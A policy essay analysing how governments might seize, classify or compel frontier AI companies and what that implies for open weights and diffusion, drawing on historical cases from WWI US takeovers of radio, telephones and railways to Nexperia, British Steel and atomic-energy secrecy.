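# State seizure of frontier AI: what the risk implies for concentrating or spreading its development

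## What a state could take from an AI company, and how

A frontier AI company trains the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. Few companies can afford to do this. In the United States they are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and perhaps xAI, and a group of Chinese companies follows some months behind. Their models write software, do research and find weaknesses in computer systems, and armies and intelligence agencies want them for much the same reasons as businesses do. Governments have in the past nationalised industries, kept private inventions secret and ordered factories to serve the army first. Each of these is a form of state seizure, which here means a government taking decisive control of private technology by appropriation, classification or compulsion.

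In February 2026, US Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth threatened to use the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law, to make Anthropic supply its technology on the Pentagon's terms (Rozenshtein, *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can’t Do to Anthropic*, 2026). Anyone who expects more threats like this might want to make frontier AI harder to seize. Companies could publish their models for everyone to download, development could spread across more companies and countries, or the law could protect AI companies better. Whether the risk of seizure is a good reason for any of these depends first on what a state could take from an AI company.

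### What the company holds

| Asset | Can a state copy it? | Can a state confiscate it? | Can a state give orders about it? | Can it leave? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model weights: the numbers that a trained model consists of | Yes, completely | Yes | Yes: run, alter or withhold the model | No |
| Compute: the specialised chips and data centres that train and run models | No | Yes, though often from a cloud company | Yes: who gets the capacity | No |
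| Unpublished methods | Partly: code and documents | Partly | Yes: keep them secret | Yes, in people's heads |
| Staff and their unwritten knowledge | No | No | Weakly, through clearances and visas | Yes, by resigning |
| Customers | No | Their contracts, but not their future business | Yes: whom the company may serve | Yes, by buying elsewhere |

Weights are the easiest of these to take because they are stored in a file that can be copied. RAND, an American policy research organisation, called them the "crown jewels" of an AI company in 2024 because they condense large investments in data, algorithms and computing. Copying the file leaves the company's original in place. A government with a copy and enough compute could run the model at once, and could also fine-tune it (train it a little further to change its behaviour), without doing its own research. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*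 (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) makes this point about thieves, but it also applies to a state.

A copied model ages quickly, however. In *Can You Nationalize a Frontier AI Lab?*, jhallard, a former technical employee of a frontier company, guesses that it would fall behind the best closed models within a quarter and might be worse within a year than what capable hobbyists run at home. This is an insider's estimate within an invented scenario, and jhallard grants that an older, reliable model is good enough for some military work. In the same scenario, the government receives the newest model but finds that it refuses some military and surveillance tasks because the company trained the refusals into the weights. The government then has to ask the company for a retrained version. The scenario probably overstates the government's dependence on the company here. A government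 that had the weights, rather than just access through the company's servers, could hire contractors to fine-tune the model, even if they did it less well.

Compute is physical, so a government cannot copy it, but it can confiscate a data centre or tell the owner whom to serve. The owner is often not the AI company. Epoch AI's *Our estimates of how much computing power is used* reports that Anthropic and OpenAI in 2026 mostly rent their capacity from cloud companies such as Google, Amazon, Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave. A government that took over Anthropic would therefore mostly be taking over rental agreements and the bills that go with them. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a reading of the prospectus that Anthropic filed before its first public sale of shares, puts the company's compute commitments at roughly $800 billion, against $131 billion on hand. The cloud companies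 also offer Anthropic's and OpenAI's models through their own services, and Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* notes that the developer may lack operational control over that capacity. An official who wanted a model served or cut off might therefore be able to start with the cloud company rather than the developer.

Unpublished methods are harder to get hold of, because they are spread across code, documents and conversations, and parts exist only in people's memories. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues report that better algorithms halved the compute needed for a fixed level of performance about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. A weight file lets its holder use one model, whereas good methods help in building later ones. The example Brass-Gershovich and colleagues give is reinforcement learning from human feedback, a way of training a model on people's judgements of its answers.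 Someone who had obtained the technique before its publication would have had no model to run, but with chips, data and engineers could have improved every later model they trained. A state would also struggle to keep methods secret by order. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) observes that outsiders still reproduce breakthroughs from scraps of information, even though leading companies publish fewer papers than they used to.

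The last thing a state could try to take is the company's researchers. According to jhallard, there is no settled formula for building a frontier model. Companies bet on trends continuing, investigate training runs that go wrong for no obvious reason, and depend on a small number of researchers whose skills are not interchangeable. California does not let employers bind them with non-compete agreements, and many are rich enough to quit on principle. Meta paid researchers from rival companies tens of millions of dollars each and had still not rejoined the leaders by early 2026. A government that replaced the chief executive couldn't make researchers work eighty hours a week. jhallard expects coercion to slow the work first, as researchers stay late less often and do more paperwork to protect themselves, and then to lead to the departure of three or four people on whom everyone else relied.

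jhallard acknowledges that this protection may not last. The more research a company automates, the fewer people it has whose resignation would hurt it. A company with 200 irreplaceable researchers falls apart under state pressure, whereas one with fifteen executives supervising automated research looks more like an ordinary defence contractor. Later evidence points the same way. Anthropic told investors in its October prospectus that its models write "a large and growing share" of its code and increasingly perform its research, including safety research (reported in Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction, the Pentagon*).

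Customers supply money and usage data that shows the company what to improve in its models. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic took in $16.8 billion in the third quarter of 2026. A new owner inherits the contracts, but customers may not renew them. Even a quarrel with the government can reduce sales. Anthropic warned in its prospectus that its dispute with the Pentagon could lead customers to delay or forgo purchases.

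### Three forms of seizure and one test

Appropriation is a government taking ownership or possession of private assets, with or without payment. Nationalisation is appropriation that transfers a whole company or industry into public ownership. The Fifth Amendment to the US Constitution requires the government to pay "just compensation" but sets no other limit on what it can seize. *Could the United States Seize Anthropic at a Discount?* (Porcaro, 2026) lists land, copyrights, patents and company shares as assets the government can seize.

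When a government classifies knowledge, it forbids the holder to publish, sell or share it. The company still owns its method and knows how to use it, but the government may be the only customer it is allowed to sell to. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* accepts classification for extremely narrow and dangerous subjects but rejects it as a main strategy for frontier AI, partly because a power to suppress ideas is so easy to abuse.

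Compulsion means that a government orders a company to provide, change or withhold a service but leaves the company's ownership unchanged. For example, it could order the company to serve the army, train a model to stop refusing requests, or switch the model off for foreign users.

Governments also tax companies, regulate them and buy from them, and nobody would call that seizure. The main test for telling these apart from seizure is who has the final decision on building, releasing and using the model. The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* (2026) uses nearly the same test. It treats nationalisation as a matter of custody, release authority, access and "ultimate decision rights", with the formal seizure of a company as only the most extreme case.

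Taxation is clearly not seizure, because the state takes part of the proceeds and the company still decides everything else. A state purchase is not seizure either, as long as the company can refuse and lose nothing more than the sale. If the state can punish a refusal by other means, such as barring the company from unrelated business, the purchase starts to look like compulsion, even though the state pays.

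Whether regulation amounts to seizure depends on how much discretion it gives officials. A medicines agency decides whether each new drug may go on sale, but people don't generally regard this as seizing the pharmaceutical industry. The agency must apply the same published criteria to every company, and courts can enforce them, so a company that meets the criteria gets its approval whether or not the officials like the company. But if the only criterion is an official's judgement, the official has the final decision. A licensing scheme for AI models could fall anywhere between these two cases. National security law tends to give officials more discretion, since courts defer to governments more on national security than on medicines.

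A state could also take over one of the three decisions without taking the others. *The End of the Foundation Model Era* (2026) compares AI with nuclear technology and predicts that governments will want control over strategic uses, but not ownership of the underlying science. If that is right, a company would first risk losing its say over use, and it may keep its say over what to build for a long time.

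### Soft nationalisation

Predictions of state control over AI often take the Manhattan Project as their model, with the US government gathering the researchers and chips into one secret programme. The alternative is soft nationalisation, in which the government gradually gains control of AI companies through rules, contracts and orders, without changing who owns them. Most of the tools for this already exist in other industries. Inspectors could work permanently inside the companies, as they do at American nuclear plants. Officials could approve large training runs beforehand, vet customers, require security clearances for researchers, classify some of the research, allocate compute or demand seats on the board. A government would use these tools one at a time or in combination as its worries grew.

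The US government would probably stop short of full public ownership. Some of the companies that develop frontier models are worth more than a trillion dollars each and have built those models into the rest of their business, so the government would struggle to afford a whole company or to separate out its AI operations. Shareholders would sue. American officials have for decades trusted private competition to produce innovation, and they would fear that a takeover would lose the lead over China they wanted to protect. Ownership would also add little, because the government can pursue its aims on cyberweapons and on keeping technology from rivals without running the companies' commercial chatbots.

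These are good reasons for a moderately worried government. They weaken a lot if the government comes to believe that AI will decide the balance of world power, or might escape human control, because states have found ways around legal and financial obstacles before when they were that frightened. The argument from price also has a separate weakness, because controlling a company can cost far less than buying it. Porcaro's case for this appears below.

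The term "soft nationalisation" is also too broad. If it covers government contracts and incident reports, then nearly every large industry has undergone some. The Cairo Review expects the United States to proceed in stages. Officials first get visibility through reports and evaluations, then require permission for some training runs and releases. The next stage brings classified development, priority for government work and secure facilities. Outright nationalisation becomes a serious option only if these measures disappoint or a crisis arrives. The decision test helps show where seizure begins. While the government only collects information, the company still makes all three decisions, so there is no seizure. Once the company needs a permission that officials can refuse at will, it no longer controls the decision on release.

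The Cairo Review says that soft nationalisation is "already underway" in the United States. One of its weaker examples is a June 2026 executive order, which gives officials up to 30 days with new models before release, but only if companies volunteer to take part. It calls China's approach "state steering" instead. Beijing has so many ways to direct private companies, from data rules to control over how compute is allocated, that it has less need to take them over.

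Compute is the clearest example of control without ownership. If the government bought up or reserved the best chips, private companies could keep their offices, staff and shareholders but be unable to train a frontier model. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) describes this as a de facto ban that would not require literal nationalisation. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) recommends a similar plan, in which advanced chips would go first, and perhaps only, to a joint project of the United States and its allies. The plan includes no law against private training, but by the decision test it is still a seizure of the power to build, because no private company could go ahead without the project's permission.

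### Three hard cases

If officials copy the weights of a company's newest model and then leave the company alone, it can still build and release what it likes, but it can no longer veto the government's use of that model. If the company had banned the model's use for mass surveillance, for example, the ban would no longer stop anybody in government. This is appropriation of a single asset, and it transfers only the decision on use. The state gains access to the model's capabilities but not exclusive control of them, because the company and its customers still have the same model and will soon have a better one. If officials come back for every new model, the arrangement becomes a standing order to supply, and it matters little that each copy becomes outdated.

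A government that buys a tenth of a company's shares at the market price, from willing sellers, is making an investment. In Porcaro's simplest illustration, a company has 100 million shares at $2 each, and buying 51 per cent of them for $102 million would bring control. A tenth would cost $20 million, and the other owners could outvote the government. A tenth would bring even less influence at Anthropic. Under the structure set out in Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a trust elects a majority of the directors, and a single share owned by the founders' company carries 50.1 per cent of the general vote. A tenth of the ordinary voting shares would carry about 5 per cent of that vote and no say over the directors the trust elects.

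The same structure makes a much smaller taking far more serious, because the trust's shares and the founders' share carry control but no claim on the company's profits. A government that took only those shares would run the company while owning almost none of its value. Porcaro suggests that a court would award a sum well below the $1.4 trillion valuation at which Anthropic hoped to sell its shares to the public. Porcaro also admits that the manoeuvre would be new, that judges might be sceptical and that engineers could leave. Still, the size of a state's holding is clearly a poor guide to whether it has seized a company. A "golden share", which gives its holder a veto over major decisions, can hand the state the final decision without any economic stake, and a tenth of the shares can matter too if the company sold them under threat.

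The last case is a government that blocks a release for a month. Something similar happened in June 2026, when US officials imposed export controls on Fable 5, an Anthropic model already on the market, as Semafor reported. The government has the final decision on release for that month, so the block is compulsion, of the kind that makes a company withhold a service. The compulsion is mild if a known rule set the one-month limit in advance and the model is released on day 31 unless officials prove their case in court. It is more severe if officials can renew the block whenever they like, because the block could then last much longer than a month.

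The company can meanwhile keep building and use the model internally, so its technical lead survives. It loses revenue, the data that users would have generated and some of its customers' trust. A month is also a long time in this industry, because the top places on the performance rankings change hands within weeks, according to jhallard, who put the American lead over China at about seven months in early 2026.

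### What concentration and diffusion mean

Concentration means that one or a few organisations, usually under one government, have frontier capability, and diffusion means that many do. People use both words for at least four different things, and a policy can increase one kind of diffusion without changing the others.

One factor is how many copies of the weights exist. With open weights, a company publishes the file for anyone to download, run and modify, and *The End of the Foundation Model Era* points out that such a file can spread around the world within hours. No government can usefully classify it after that. But downloading the model doesn't make people developers, because they still lack the methods, staff and chips to train its successor.

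Another measure of concentration is the number of developers. The plan to send the best chips to an allied project would, by its own estimate, reduce the number of frontier projects from perhaps four to perhaps one. A third measure is the number of jurisdictions. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) notes that only a few states, such as the United States and China, have companies able to train models of this size. Four companies in California that compete in the same market are still concentrated when it comes to seizure, because one government can reach all of them at once.

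Epoch AI calculates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71 per cent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63 per cent in early 2024. The number of companies training models could double without changing that share if the new ones all rented compute from these five. Likewise, millions of savers can own shares in an AI company while a handful of founders control the votes. According to Porcaro, Mark Zuckerberg owns about 13 per cent of Meta and controls 61 per cent of its votes.

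*The AI Risk Spectrum* argues that concentrating AI in companies has much the same effect on individuals as concentrating it in states, because they have less power in either case. That may be true for some purposes, but the paper overlooks the possibility that matters most here, that the first kind of concentration could lead to the second. If only a few companies build powerful AI, a government needs to deal with only those companies to get it.

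Some diffusion will happen whatever anyone decides. *The Economics of AI Counterproliferation* (Sytsma, 2026) models how the cost of reproducing a capability falls after its first demonstration, as hardware and algorithms improve and knowledge spreads. Publishing a model's weights speeds this up for that model. The comparison is therefore between a capability spreading now and spreading somewhat later, and a state that seizes a company gains the time in between.

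If seizure is likely, that could favour openness (open weights), distribution (more developers in more countries), legal insulation (constitutional, statutory, contractual and ownership arrangements that make seizure slower, costlier or unlawful), or none of these. Any of the three remedies is justified only if seizure is likely enough to plan around and state control would be worse than the private control it replaces. The remedy must also protect what the state wants. Open weights don't protect a company's data centres, and a government that is content to give a company orders can do so despite a law against nationalisation. Finally, the remedy must do less damage than the seizures it prevents. This is especially hard for open weights, because nobody can recall a published file.

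## Governments taking over private industries and patents

The United States entered the First World War in April 1917, and within two years its government had taken over radio stations, railways, telephones and telegraphs, pressed aircraft makers into pooling their patents, and confiscated the German chemical industry's American patents. Private companies had developed all of this, and much of it was among the most advanced technology of the time. In two recent European cases, the chipmaker Nexperia and the steelmaker British Steel, the government first took control while the owner kept the shares.

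| What the state took | Owners | Legal power | Payment | How it ended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US radio stations, 1917 | American and British-controlled companies | Radio Act of 1912 | Compensation; the Navy also bought some companies | Private again by 1920, under a new American company |
| US railways, 1917 | American | Army Appropriations Act of 1916 | On terms set by Congress | Returned in March 1920 |
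| US aircraft patents, 1917 | American | Threat of compulsory purchase | Low royalties | Owners kept the patents but not the power to set terms |
| US telephones and telegraphs, 1918 | American | Resolution of Congress, July 1918 | Guaranteed dividends and costs | Returned after one year |
| German chemical patents, 1917–19 | German | Trading with the Enemy Act | Royalties went to an American foundation | Never returned |
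| Control of Nexperia, 2025 | Chinese | Dutch emergency law and a company court | None so far | Still in dispute |
| Control of British Steel, 2025 | Chinese | Emergency act of Parliament | Valuation to come | Nationalised in July 2026 |

### Radio

The US Navy wanted control of radio before the United States entered the First World War. *The Wires Go to War* (Janson and Yoo, 2013) describes a December 1916 bill that would have let the Navy take over the whole radio system. The bill died in committee, but the Radio Act of 1912 already allowed the president to close or take over any station in wartime. President Woodrow Wilson used that power in April 1917, on the day the United States entered the war. The Navy absorbed more than fifty commercial stations and closed the rest. Amateurs had to certify that they had lowered their antennas and sealed their equipment.

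State control did resolve a patent deadlock over the vacuum tube, the part that made modern radio possible. Several rival owners held the necessary patents, so nobody could build a good tube without infringing. Franklin Roosevelt, then a senior Navy official, promised to cover manufacturers' liability for infringement. Congress later confirmed that the patent holders could sue only the government, and manufacturers could finally combine the inventions.

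Ten days after the armistice, Wilson and his navy secretary, Josephus Daniels, backed a bill to give the Navy permanent control of radio. The bill failed, largely because the Navy had alienated both the radio companies and the amateurs and was quarrelling with the Army, the Post Office and the Commerce Department over who should control the industry. The Navy had also bought up radio companies during the war, which angered Congress so much that there were calls to impeach Daniels. A second attempt in July 1919 met similar opposition.

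The state then stopped running radio but chose who would own it, so the Navy got much of what it wanted without owning anything. The Navy believed that British interests controlled American Marconi, a leading radio company, and refused to let radio go back to its old owners. It asked Owen Young, General Electric's general counsel, to set up a new firm, the Radio Corporation of America (RCA). RCA's charter reserved its top posts for US citizens and limited foreigners to 20 per cent of the shares. American Marconi transferred all its assets to RCA in exchange for stock. RCA, General Electric and AT&T then licensed their patents to one another, which settled the patent problem in peacetime too, but created a government-approved monopoly.

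### Telephones and railways

Postmaster General Albert Burleson had called for public ownership of the telephones since 1913. A bill for this was introduced in January 1918 but died in committee. By June he was arguing that, in wartime, spies might listen in and a strike might paralyse the network. President Wilson promised to use the power to take over the network only if telegraph workers went on strike, and the House passed a temporary version of the bill by 222 votes to 4. Wilson signed it on 16 July 1918 and used the power six days later, although no strike had begun.

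The Post Office did not know how to run a telephone network, so Burleson told every manager and operator to carry on as before. In December he handed operations to a board made up entirely of industry executives. Under a generous contract, the government maintained AT&T's dividend of eight dollars a share, paid its taxes and covered its losses, so the company kept its old rate of return while the public carried the risk. Burleson raised charges by roughly $50 million, but the Treasury still had to pay about $13 million.

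The lasting effect was on competition. AT&T's share of the market had fallen below half by 1907, and rival networks served many American cities. Burleson, who thought competition wasteful, ordered companies to draw up merger plans and approved 34 consolidations of competing telephone systems. Janson and Yoo argue that he did more than AT&T's president to bring back the telephone monopoly. If they are right, twelve months of state control shaped the industry for decades after the owners got their property back.

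Burleson's order taking control of the Atlantic cables is dated 18 November 1918, a week after the fighting had stopped. One company, the Commercial Cable Company, refused to merge its cable operations with those of its chief rival, Western Union, so Burleson put Western Union in charge of Commercial's cables. When Commercial still resisted, he removed its officers, directors and owners from any supervisory role.

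The government gave the wires back partly because the law required it to once a peace treaty was ratified, and partly because by then almost nobody wanted it to keep them. Customers resented the higher charges. State regulators had fought the increases and lost in the Supreme Court, which ruled 8–1 that the war power covered even local rates. Unions found the government harder to bargain with than the companies, and telephone workers in New England went on strike in April 1919.

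Cost was another obstacle. AT&T told Congress that each new telephone required about $150 of investment and that it had installed 168,000 in the first three months of 1919, a total of about $25 million. A wartime document, *Government Assumption of Control over Telegraph, Telephone, and Cable Systems*, puts the physical value of the Bell system at about $1.2 billion and treats the cost of buying it as the main public objection to keeping it. A government that permanently took over a frontier AI company would face the same problem on a larger scale, because it would have to pay for the company's compute.

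The railway takeover was closer to a rescue. Years of mismanagement and tight price regulation had left the railways in disarray, and wartime traffic to the Atlantic ports pushed them close to collapse. Many railway companies welcomed the takeover in December 1917 as a shelter from competition. The government raised rates by 28 per cent, increased wages, extended the eight-hour day to all railway workers and ran a substantial deficit. Neither the owners nor the unions were eager for government control to end, but the businesses that paid the freight charges pressed for it. Congress returned the lines in March 1920 and guaranteed a 5.5 per cent return on investment for two years.

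### The aircraft patent pool

In a patent pool, several owners agree to license their patents on common terms. The American aircraft pool of 1917 came about because Army and Navy officials said that the Wright brothers' patent was holding back aeroplane production. Katznelson writes in *The $84 Billion Patent Litigation Fallacy* (2016) that the officials had no evidence for this but persuaded Congress to authorise condemnation, the compulsory purchase of the patents. The owners joined the pool instead. Katznelson and the management scholar John Howells noted in a summary for Oxford University Press (2014) that the royalty on the Wright patent fell to 1 per cent. In 1917 Congress had also recognised 5 per cent as a fair royalty for an enemy-owned patent.

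Whether patents had blocked production is still in dispute. Katznelson and Howells (2015), in *The myth of the early aviation patent hold-up*, argue that officials invented the problem. The Wright company had won its case against Glenn Curtiss, the main infringer, but never stopped him from building aeroplanes, and he went on to lead the American industry. Patent Progress' *Yes, The Aviation Industry Was Nearly Derailed by the Wright Brothers’ Patent* (2015) replied that one of the paper's major contentions was inaccurate. Both sides wrote with the patent reforms then before Congress in mind.

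The historian Tom Crouch, quoted by the economics blog Conversable Economist (2015), has no doubt that American aviation was far behind Europe's by 1917. Apart from naval crews in Curtiss flying boats, American airmen went into combat in European designs. But Crouch finds little solid evidence that the patent suits were to blame, so the case for a real patent hold-up looks weak. The government was by far the largest buyer of aircraft, and the supposed emergency let it push down the price without seizing any patents. The Pentagon was also a customer arguing over terms when it threatened Anthropic in 2026, which is a reason to check such claims of necessity before accepting them.

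### The German chemical patents

The best measurements of how seizure affects technology come from the American chemical industry. Before the First World War, German firms dominated synthetic organic chemistry, which produced dyes and many medicines. Between 1900 and 1910 they received about 70 per cent of US patents on synthetic organic compounds. The Trading with the Enemy Act of October 1917 let American firms use enemy patents that served the war effort. Congress strengthened the act in stages, and a week before the armistice it confiscated all enemy-owned patents. From 1919 the Chemical Foundation licensed them cheaply to American firms.

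Moser and Voena (2012), in *Compulsory Licensing*, asked whether American chemists invented more afterwards in the fields where these licences became available. They collected 128,953 US patents from 1875 to 1939 and sorted them into 7,248 narrow technical subclasses. American firms had taken licences on 727 German-owned patents, which fell into 336 of the subclasses. Moser and Voena then compared the change in American patenting in these 336 with the change in the others, a method called difference-in-differences. In simplified form, they estimated:

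*American patents in a subclass and year = β × (licensed subclass, after 1918) + γ × (foreign patents) + subclass effect + year effect + error*

The subclass effect controls for permanent differences between fields, and the year effect controls for anything that affected all of chemistry at once, such as tariffs or better education. β is then the extra American patenting associated with licensing. The main estimate was 0.151 extra patents per subclass per year, an increase of about a quarter over the average of 0.619. Other versions of the estimate gave increases of between 16 and 40 per cent, and the paper's headline figure is 20 per cent.

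The evidence that the licences caused the increase in American inventions is fairly convincing, even though American firms chose which patents to license and might have picked fields that were about to grow anyway. Moser and Voena found that licensed and unlicensed fields had followed similar trends before the war, and that French inventors, who could not use the licences, showed no increase in the same fields. The firms had also mostly chosen fields where Americans were weak. Before the war, Americans had accounted for 50 per cent of inventions in the licensed subclasses, compared with 85 per cent across all the subclasses with patents available to license. When Moser and Voena used the number of confiscated patents in each subclass to correct for the firms' choices, the estimated effect grew.

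But the benefit was slow to arrive, becoming statistically detectable in 1927 and reaching full strength only in the early 1930s. Allowing for the time needed to process an application, the largest effects came six to nine years after most of the licences. The patents left out much of what a manufacturer needed to know. BASF had described the temperatures and pressures of its process for making ammonia but not the catalyst, and American firms needed nearly a decade to replicate it. Du Pont's first batches of indigo, a blue dye, came out green. The Winthrop Chemical Company acquired Bayer's American machinery along with its patents but still couldn't make the 63 drugs it was supposed to sell, because the government had jailed or deported the German supervisors and nobody else knew how to run the machines.

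German firms also kept inventing. *Does Compulsory Licensing Discourage Invention?* (Baten, Bianchi and Moser, 2015) examined 79,591 chemical patents filed in Germany between 1900 and 1930. After 1918, German inventors applied for about three more patents a year in fields where Americans had taken licences than in other fields, an increase of 28 per cent. Some of the extra patents were probably defensive and of little value, but the increase was still 17 per cent among patents renewed for at least five years. The increase was strongest in fields that had previously had little competition, which suggests that German firms were responding to new rivals. The size of the effect is somewhat uncertain because patenting in the licensed fields may already have been growing slightly faster before 1918.

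These results give only limited support to the view that seizure is harmless. The German firms lost their rights in one foreign market but kept their laboratories, staff and domestic patents. The American government also spread the technology by offering licences to any American firm on equal terms, so the case is poor evidence about a state that keeps exclusive control of what it seizes. The comparison with AI also depends on the asset. A government that obtained an AI company's written methods might struggle for years, as Winthrop did, whereas copied model weights would work at once.

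### Control without ownership

Nexperia is a Dutch chipmaker owned by Wingtech, a Chinese electronics group. In autumn 2025 the Dutch economics minister invoked the 1952 Goods Availability Act, which gave him the power to block the company's decisions. A company court in Amsterdam meanwhile suspended the chief executive, Wingtech's founder Zhang Xuezheng, and put Wingtech's shares under outside management. The minister suspended his order that November, but the court's measures stayed in force, leaving Wingtech as the owner of a company it no longer ran.

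A year later the dispute had grown. AsiaOne's *Chinese court freezes $381m of Nexperia assets in Wingtech case* (2026) reports that a Chinese court froze up to 2.14 billion yuan (about €270 million) of assets in a case Wingtech had brought. In November 2026 the Amsterdam court ordered Wingtech to withdraw some of its claims in China or pay penalties of up to €300 million. Wingtech said it would appeal and that the ruling had no force in China (Global Times, *Wingtech to appeal Dutch court's provisional ruling on Nexperia dispute*, 2026). The officials the court had put in charge began to look for investors who might buy a minority or even a majority stake. Evertiq's *Nexperia officials to sound out investors* (2026) reports that Wingtech accuses them of proposing to separate the Chinese operations from the rest, while the officials deny any plan to divide the company. A forced sale would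 resemble what happened to American Marconi in 1919.

The British government took control of British Steel in 2025 and nationalised it fifteen months later, in July 2026. The company's Chinese owner, Jingye, had said it was considering closing the blast furnaces at Scunthorpe, the last in the country to make steel from raw materials. Parliament passed an emergency law within a day, and the government began running the plant while Jingye kept the shares. Whether Jingye gets any compensation for the nationalisation will depend on an independent valuation, according to ABC News' *Chinese company demands compensation from the UK over British Steel nationalization* (2026). Jingye calls the amount on offer "virtually zero" and has begun consultations under an investment treaty, according to Global Times' *China's Jingye Group demands full compensation from UK over British Steel nationalization*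 (2026). It was still demanding payment in late August, according to Arnoldi's *Chinese steelmaker Jingye warns UK government may deter more international investment* (2026).

In both cases, the government has found it hard to keep control of a company it doesn't own, though two cases are limited evidence. The owner has a strong incentive to sue and little incentive to invest, and the government has to fund a business that isn't legally its own. The government is likely to end up returning control, buying the company or finding it another owner.

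### Emergencies, returns and missing cases

The war supplied the legal power or the pretext in all five American cases, but in two of them officials had wanted control for years. The Navy wanted radio and Burleson wanted the telephones, and the war brought them votes they could not get in peacetime. An emergency may therefore explain the timing of a seizure better than the motive for it. Congress accepted Burleson's bill only because it would expire with the peace, and that deadline helped to end the takeover. Competition with China over AI has no comparable end point, so an emergency law for AI that applied "for the duration" could stay in force for a very long time.

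Whether owners get their property back seems to depend heavily on their nationality. The American owners of the railways and telephones got theirs back within about two years. American Marconi, the German chemical firms and Jingye never did, and Wingtech hasn't so far. Domestic owners can lobby and sue at home, and their customers and workers vote. When the owner is foreign, governments often object to the foreign ownership itself. If this pattern holds, a US takeover of an American AI company would probably be temporary and well compensated, like AT&T's, but the pattern rests on a handful of cases. The company's subsidiaries and data centres in other countries would be in a position more like Nexperia's.

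The cases also support the idea that staff are the hardest thing to take. The telephone network kept working because Burleson left its staff in their jobs and paid their employer well. Winthrop had the patents and machines but not the staff, so it couldn't make the drugs. Resistance by managers is weaker protection, though. When the Commercial Cable Company refused to obey, Burleson turned to a competitor that knew the business. A government at odds with one AI company could likewise turn to another, as long as that company's staff were willing to help.

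These cases are a small and unusual sample. Five of the seven happened during one war and under one president, at a time when every other major country already had publicly owned telephones. Adding other famous cases, such as the oil nationalisations, atomic energy or President Truman's seizure of the steel mills in 1952, would not remove the problem, because people remember them for their drama. Histories tend to leave out short takeovers that ended quietly. Janson and Yoo note that many histories of the American telephone industry don't mention the year of government control. The German patents have a similar bias, since economists could measure the effect only because patents are easy to count, and nobody has counted the telephone lines or inventions that never appeared because of Burleson.

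Failed attempts are even easier to miss. Between 1916 and 1919, Congress considered at least four bills that would have put radio or the telephones under federal control without limiting it to wartime, and passed none of them. A list of completed seizures leaves those bills out, so it makes permanent nationalisation look more common than it was, even in the years when the American government was taking over more private technology than ever before.

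## Governments making private research secret

Making private research secret costs a government far less than taking over a business such as a railway, which it then has to run and pay for. The owner keeps the company, the laboratory and the staff, and the government only forbids them to pass on what they know. The United States has tried hardest to do this with atomic energy and with cryptography, the mathematics of codes. It mostly succeeded with atomic weapons, but by 2000 it had given up most of its controls on cryptography.

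### Atomic energy

The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 made a new civilian agency, the Atomic Energy Commission, the owner of all fissile material (the uranium and plutonium that can sustain a chain reaction) and of nearly all the plants that produced it. Congress cancelled existing patents that were useful only for weapons or for making fissile material, with compensation, and allowed no new ones. Companies such as General Electric still ran the plants, but as contractors.

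The Act also created a category called Restricted Data, which covered information on atomic weapons, on producing fissile material and on using it to generate power, unless the Commission had released it. Such information was secret even if no official had classified it. If a physicist with no government job worked out a bomb design at home, the design was Restricted Data from the start, and the physicist could commit a crime by telling a colleague. Lawyers call such information "born secret". This went a good deal further than other classification rules, which mostly bind people who accepted them in return for a job or a contract.

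The government relaxed its monopoly after eight years, when American companies wanted to build power stations and other countries were developing their own reactors. The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 let companies own reactors under licence, see restricted data they needed for civilian work, and patent civilian inventions. The government kept ownership of the fuel until 1964 and never gave up its monopoly on weapons. It could open up civilian work while keeping control of weapons because it could track the nuclear material, which it leased to reactor owners.

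Even at its strictest, the policy did not stop determined states from building nuclear weapons. The Soviet Union tested a bomb in 1949, with help from spies in the American project. Britain, which the 1946 Act had cut off from American results, tested its own in 1952. The policy did keep private companies and individuals from developing weapons independently, and it probably slowed smaller countries.

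The main court test of the born-secret rule came in 1979. Howard Morland, a freelance writer, had worked out the principles of the hydrogen bomb for an article in *The Progressive*, a political magazine. The managing editor sent the draft to the Department of Energy to check its accuracy, according to *U.S. v. The Progressive*, an encyclopedia entry on the case. The government instead went to court to stop publication.

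In *United States v. Progressive, Inc.* (1979), Judge Robert Warren banned *The Progressive* from printing the technical parts of an article on the hydrogen bomb. He accepted that nobody could build such a bomb in a basement, because it takes a large industry and many skilled people. But he thought the article could help a medium-sized country avoid dead ends. His example was a group of French physicists in the late 1930s. For about a year they overlooked that the neutrons from one fission could cause further fissions, and a single hint could have saved them that time.

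Warren then reasoned that wrongly silencing the magazine could be corrected later, whereas a nuclear war could not. This is a weak way to decide such cases on its own, because it ignores how likely the article was to lead to a war. An official could make the same argument about almost any research by describing a bad enough outcome, and could easily do so for AI research.

The defendants soon found that the government had declassified two reports by mistake and left them on the open shelves of the Los Alamos library for several years. Both sides agreed that one report revealed all three concepts that the government called the essential secret. Warren still kept the ban in June, ruling that an accidental release did not put the reports in the public domain. In September a newspaper printed a letter containing much of the same information, and the government dropped the case before an appeals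 court could rule. The ban had lasted six months and nineteen days, according to *The H-Bomb Case*. The article appeared in November, and independent experts argued that it contained no secret, according to Today in Civil Liberties History's *The Secret That Exploded*.

### Secret patents

For most other technologies, the government relies on the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951. Under the Act, patent examiners screen each new application and send sensitive ones to defence agencies. If an agency decides that publication would harm national security, the Commissioner of Patents must issue a secrecy order and withhold the patent, according to Sierra IP Law's *Invention Secrecy Act of 1951*. An inventor who then discloses the invention without permission risks two years in prison and a $10,000 fine. The mildest orders forbid export but let the inventor do ordinary business within the country, and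 the strictest forbid all disclosure, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Invention Secrecy*.

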